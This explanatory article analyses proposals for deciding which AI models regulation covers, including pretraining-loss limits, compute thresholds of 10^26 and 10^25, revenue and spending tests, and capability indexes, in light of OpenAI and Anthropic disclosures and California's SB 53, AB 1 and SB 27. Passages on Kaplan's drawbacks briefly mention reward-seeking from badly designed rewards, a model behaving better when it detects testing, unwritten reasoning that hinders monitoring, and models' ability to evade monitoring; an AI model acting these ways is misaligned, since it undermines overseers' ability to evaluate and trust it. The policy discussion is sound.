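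Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects major new abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model had already reached 0.732 in November. On the recent trend, the loss would fall the remaining 0.03 to 0.05 in two and a half to four months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a bill.

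Loss per token is difficult to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of 0.25. The loss per token is 1.39 for a model that treats the word as a single token, but 0.69 for one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text.

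Because the measure is tied to text prediction, it also could not classify an image generator or a protein model.

### Similar loss, different ability

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss trend and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

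One is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. The scores are on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
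| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses come from different test texts, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

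Kaplan also objects that developers can make the loss look worse with almost no downside. They usually reduce the size of each parameter update toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule, report a higher loss and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't object, because they don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. Kaplan argues that a company can lower its score on a capability index only by weakening its product or lying. The distinction is fair as long as the official test uses the version of the model that customers get.

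The last drawback is that limiting pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier because a badly designed reward can train a model to pursue high scores. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. On an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

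This is weak evidence for such an important claim. It comes from four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. A stronger pretrained model can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. The evidence for the first drawback is much stronger, because the same pattern appears in models from both companies.

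Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would also track models' general ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the 10^26 line

According to the same post, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that Anthropic clarified that the total includes post-training, so it covers the main kinds of training that California counts.

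Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so nobody outside the company can list which ones the state laws cover. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the Fable models and perhaps Opus 5.5 may still exceed the threshold. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could match its ability with a third as many, or about 10^26, which is roughly the legal threshold.

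Under California's law, a company with revenue above $500 million, one model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and four trained with 6 × 10^25 would be a large frontier developer, because the first model is above the law's compute threshold. But its duties to publish reports and assess catastrophic risk would not cover the other four, since they apply only to frontier models. If the company had only those four and did not plan to train a model above the threshold, it would have no duties under the law, however capable the four models were.

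Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations for a single training run, even if nothing restricted its research. Much of its compute would still go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek-R1 had already shown that a company catching up with the leaders could fall below a compute threshold. The Claude models are a more serious problem for the 10^26 threshold, since some of them are among the most capable available. They show that a fixed threshold can miss the leading models even if those models use the most compute, because weaker rivals may have used even less.

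The disclosure also casts doubt on forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. Crowell cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models. If estimates for other developers are also too high, fewer models than forecast will exceed the threshold.

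### Competing remedies

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold, regulate companies by their size, or measure capability. The table shows how these options would apply to five hypothetical models. A "large" company has more than $500 million in revenue. The capability measure compares each model with a leading model.

| Developer and model | 10^26 | 10^25, large developers only | Company size alone | Capability measure |
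|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, leading model, 6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large company, leading model, 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large company, weak model, 8 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Start-up, weak model, 2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up, distilled model near the frontier, 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

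The capability measure gets every case right, but only because the example assumes that somebody has tested all five models accurately.

### A threshold of 10^25

According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would amend SB 53 to adopt the same threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists the bill's other main changes as stronger enforcement and evaluators who work inside the companies.

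Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would still give early notice and would match the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would probably cover many of the Claude models that fall below 10^26, but how many is unclear because Anthropic says only that their compute was "considerably less."

The improvement may not last. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about 15 months of progress. At Ho and colleagues' lower estimate of fourfold a year, it offsets 20 months, and at their estimate of twentyfold, it offsets nine.

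How much a lower compute threshold would burden small developers depends on the rules attached to it. Training with 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at 2024 prices, which a start-up can raise. SB 53 gives frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but they don't have to publish a safety framework. If California lowered the threshold and kept both levels of duties, more small companies would have the lighter ones. Applying the lower threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic reportedly proposes, would exempt those companies.

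### Revenue and spending tests

Company size is easy to check from accounts, and better algorithms don't make a revenue test obsolete. A revenue test also fits the way leading companies now use compute, since a large research budget can produce a strong model from a modest final training run. However, SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties. The model must first pass 10^26 operations, so the revenue test doesn't catch the models that Anthropic described.

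Revenue is also a poor measure of a young company. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors could train a leading model without having any sales. A spending test would cover such a company, and State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced on the same day as AB 1, includes one. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months. The $1 billion includes staff pay as well as compute.

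This differs from the cost condition that California lawmakers added to SB 1047 in 2024, which applied to the training of a single model. A company's total research budget can keep growing even as training one model gets cheaper each year, so a company-wide test is less likely to become lax.

SB 27 would limit the share of compute that these developers can devote to frontier AI research. It would also require them to wait after training a frontier model before using it in that research. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

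Lifland and colleagues support the bill but see its compute threshold as a serious loophole, because a company could do its AI research with models trained on less than 10^25 operations, which are exempt from the waiting period. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for a new model of that size to outperform older, larger models that have completed the waiting period. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

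Whether they are right depends on how fast training efficiency improves. If it improves sixfold a year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with 2.4 × 10^25. Matching a six-month-old model trained with 10^26 would require a hundredfold improvement a year, far beyond most estimates. The loophole is therefore most serious if leading models are trained with only two or three times 10^25 FLOP, which is possible given Anthropic's disclosure.

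The spending test has a similar weakness. Only research on models above 10^25 counts toward the $1 billion, so a developer could stay below the limit by doing more of its work on smaller models. Lifland and colleagues also worry that large companies could leave restricted research to start-ups and later benefit from the results. But a test that counted all AI research could cover a company that spent $1 billion on warehouse robots and never built a general model, so some minimum level of general ability or compute is still useful.

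### A capability measure

Neither new bill appears to use a capability score to decide which models it covers. AB 1 defines "dangerous capability", but Mowshowitz describes the change in model coverage as a lower compute threshold. SB 27 would require very large developers, identified by their spending and compute, to report their models' capabilities, surveys of their employees, and how they divide their compute.

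Of the three remedies, only a capability test would catch the start-up's distilled model in the table. According to SB 53's findings, new legislation may be needed for this kind of model.

One objection is that long agent tests could be very expensive for a start-up. The state could run those tests itself. It could also exempt clearly weak models, such as small versions of an older open model. Thousands of people fine-tune these every month, and testing them all would achieve little.

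Uncertainty about whether a model will meet the threshold is harder to avoid, because California's review favours tests that can be applied before training, and a capability index can only score a trained model. Even if compute triggered the early precautions and a capability score were used later, a developer that expected a score near the capability threshold would have to plan for falling on either side of it.

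Anthropic's own figures show why a regulator would need to control the tests. 机器之心 reports that they give index values of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, 177.4 for Opus 5.5 and 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in the public one. If the legal threshold were 177, the law would cover Opus 5.5 but not Astra, although the one-point difference could easily come from the configurations.

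The frontier also includes unreleased models. In November, Anthropic had one with an index value of 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. The state laws require large developers to assess the risks of using frontier models internally, but outside testers cannot benchmark a model without access to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting independent evaluators, and AB 1 would write such access into law.

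From July 2027, SB 27 would allow California's Office of Emergency Services to limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. If the office limited progress in capability, it would have to choose a measure. Among the OpenAI models in Kaplan's table, GPT-4.5 and o3 would rank in opposite orders on pretraining loss and the capability index.
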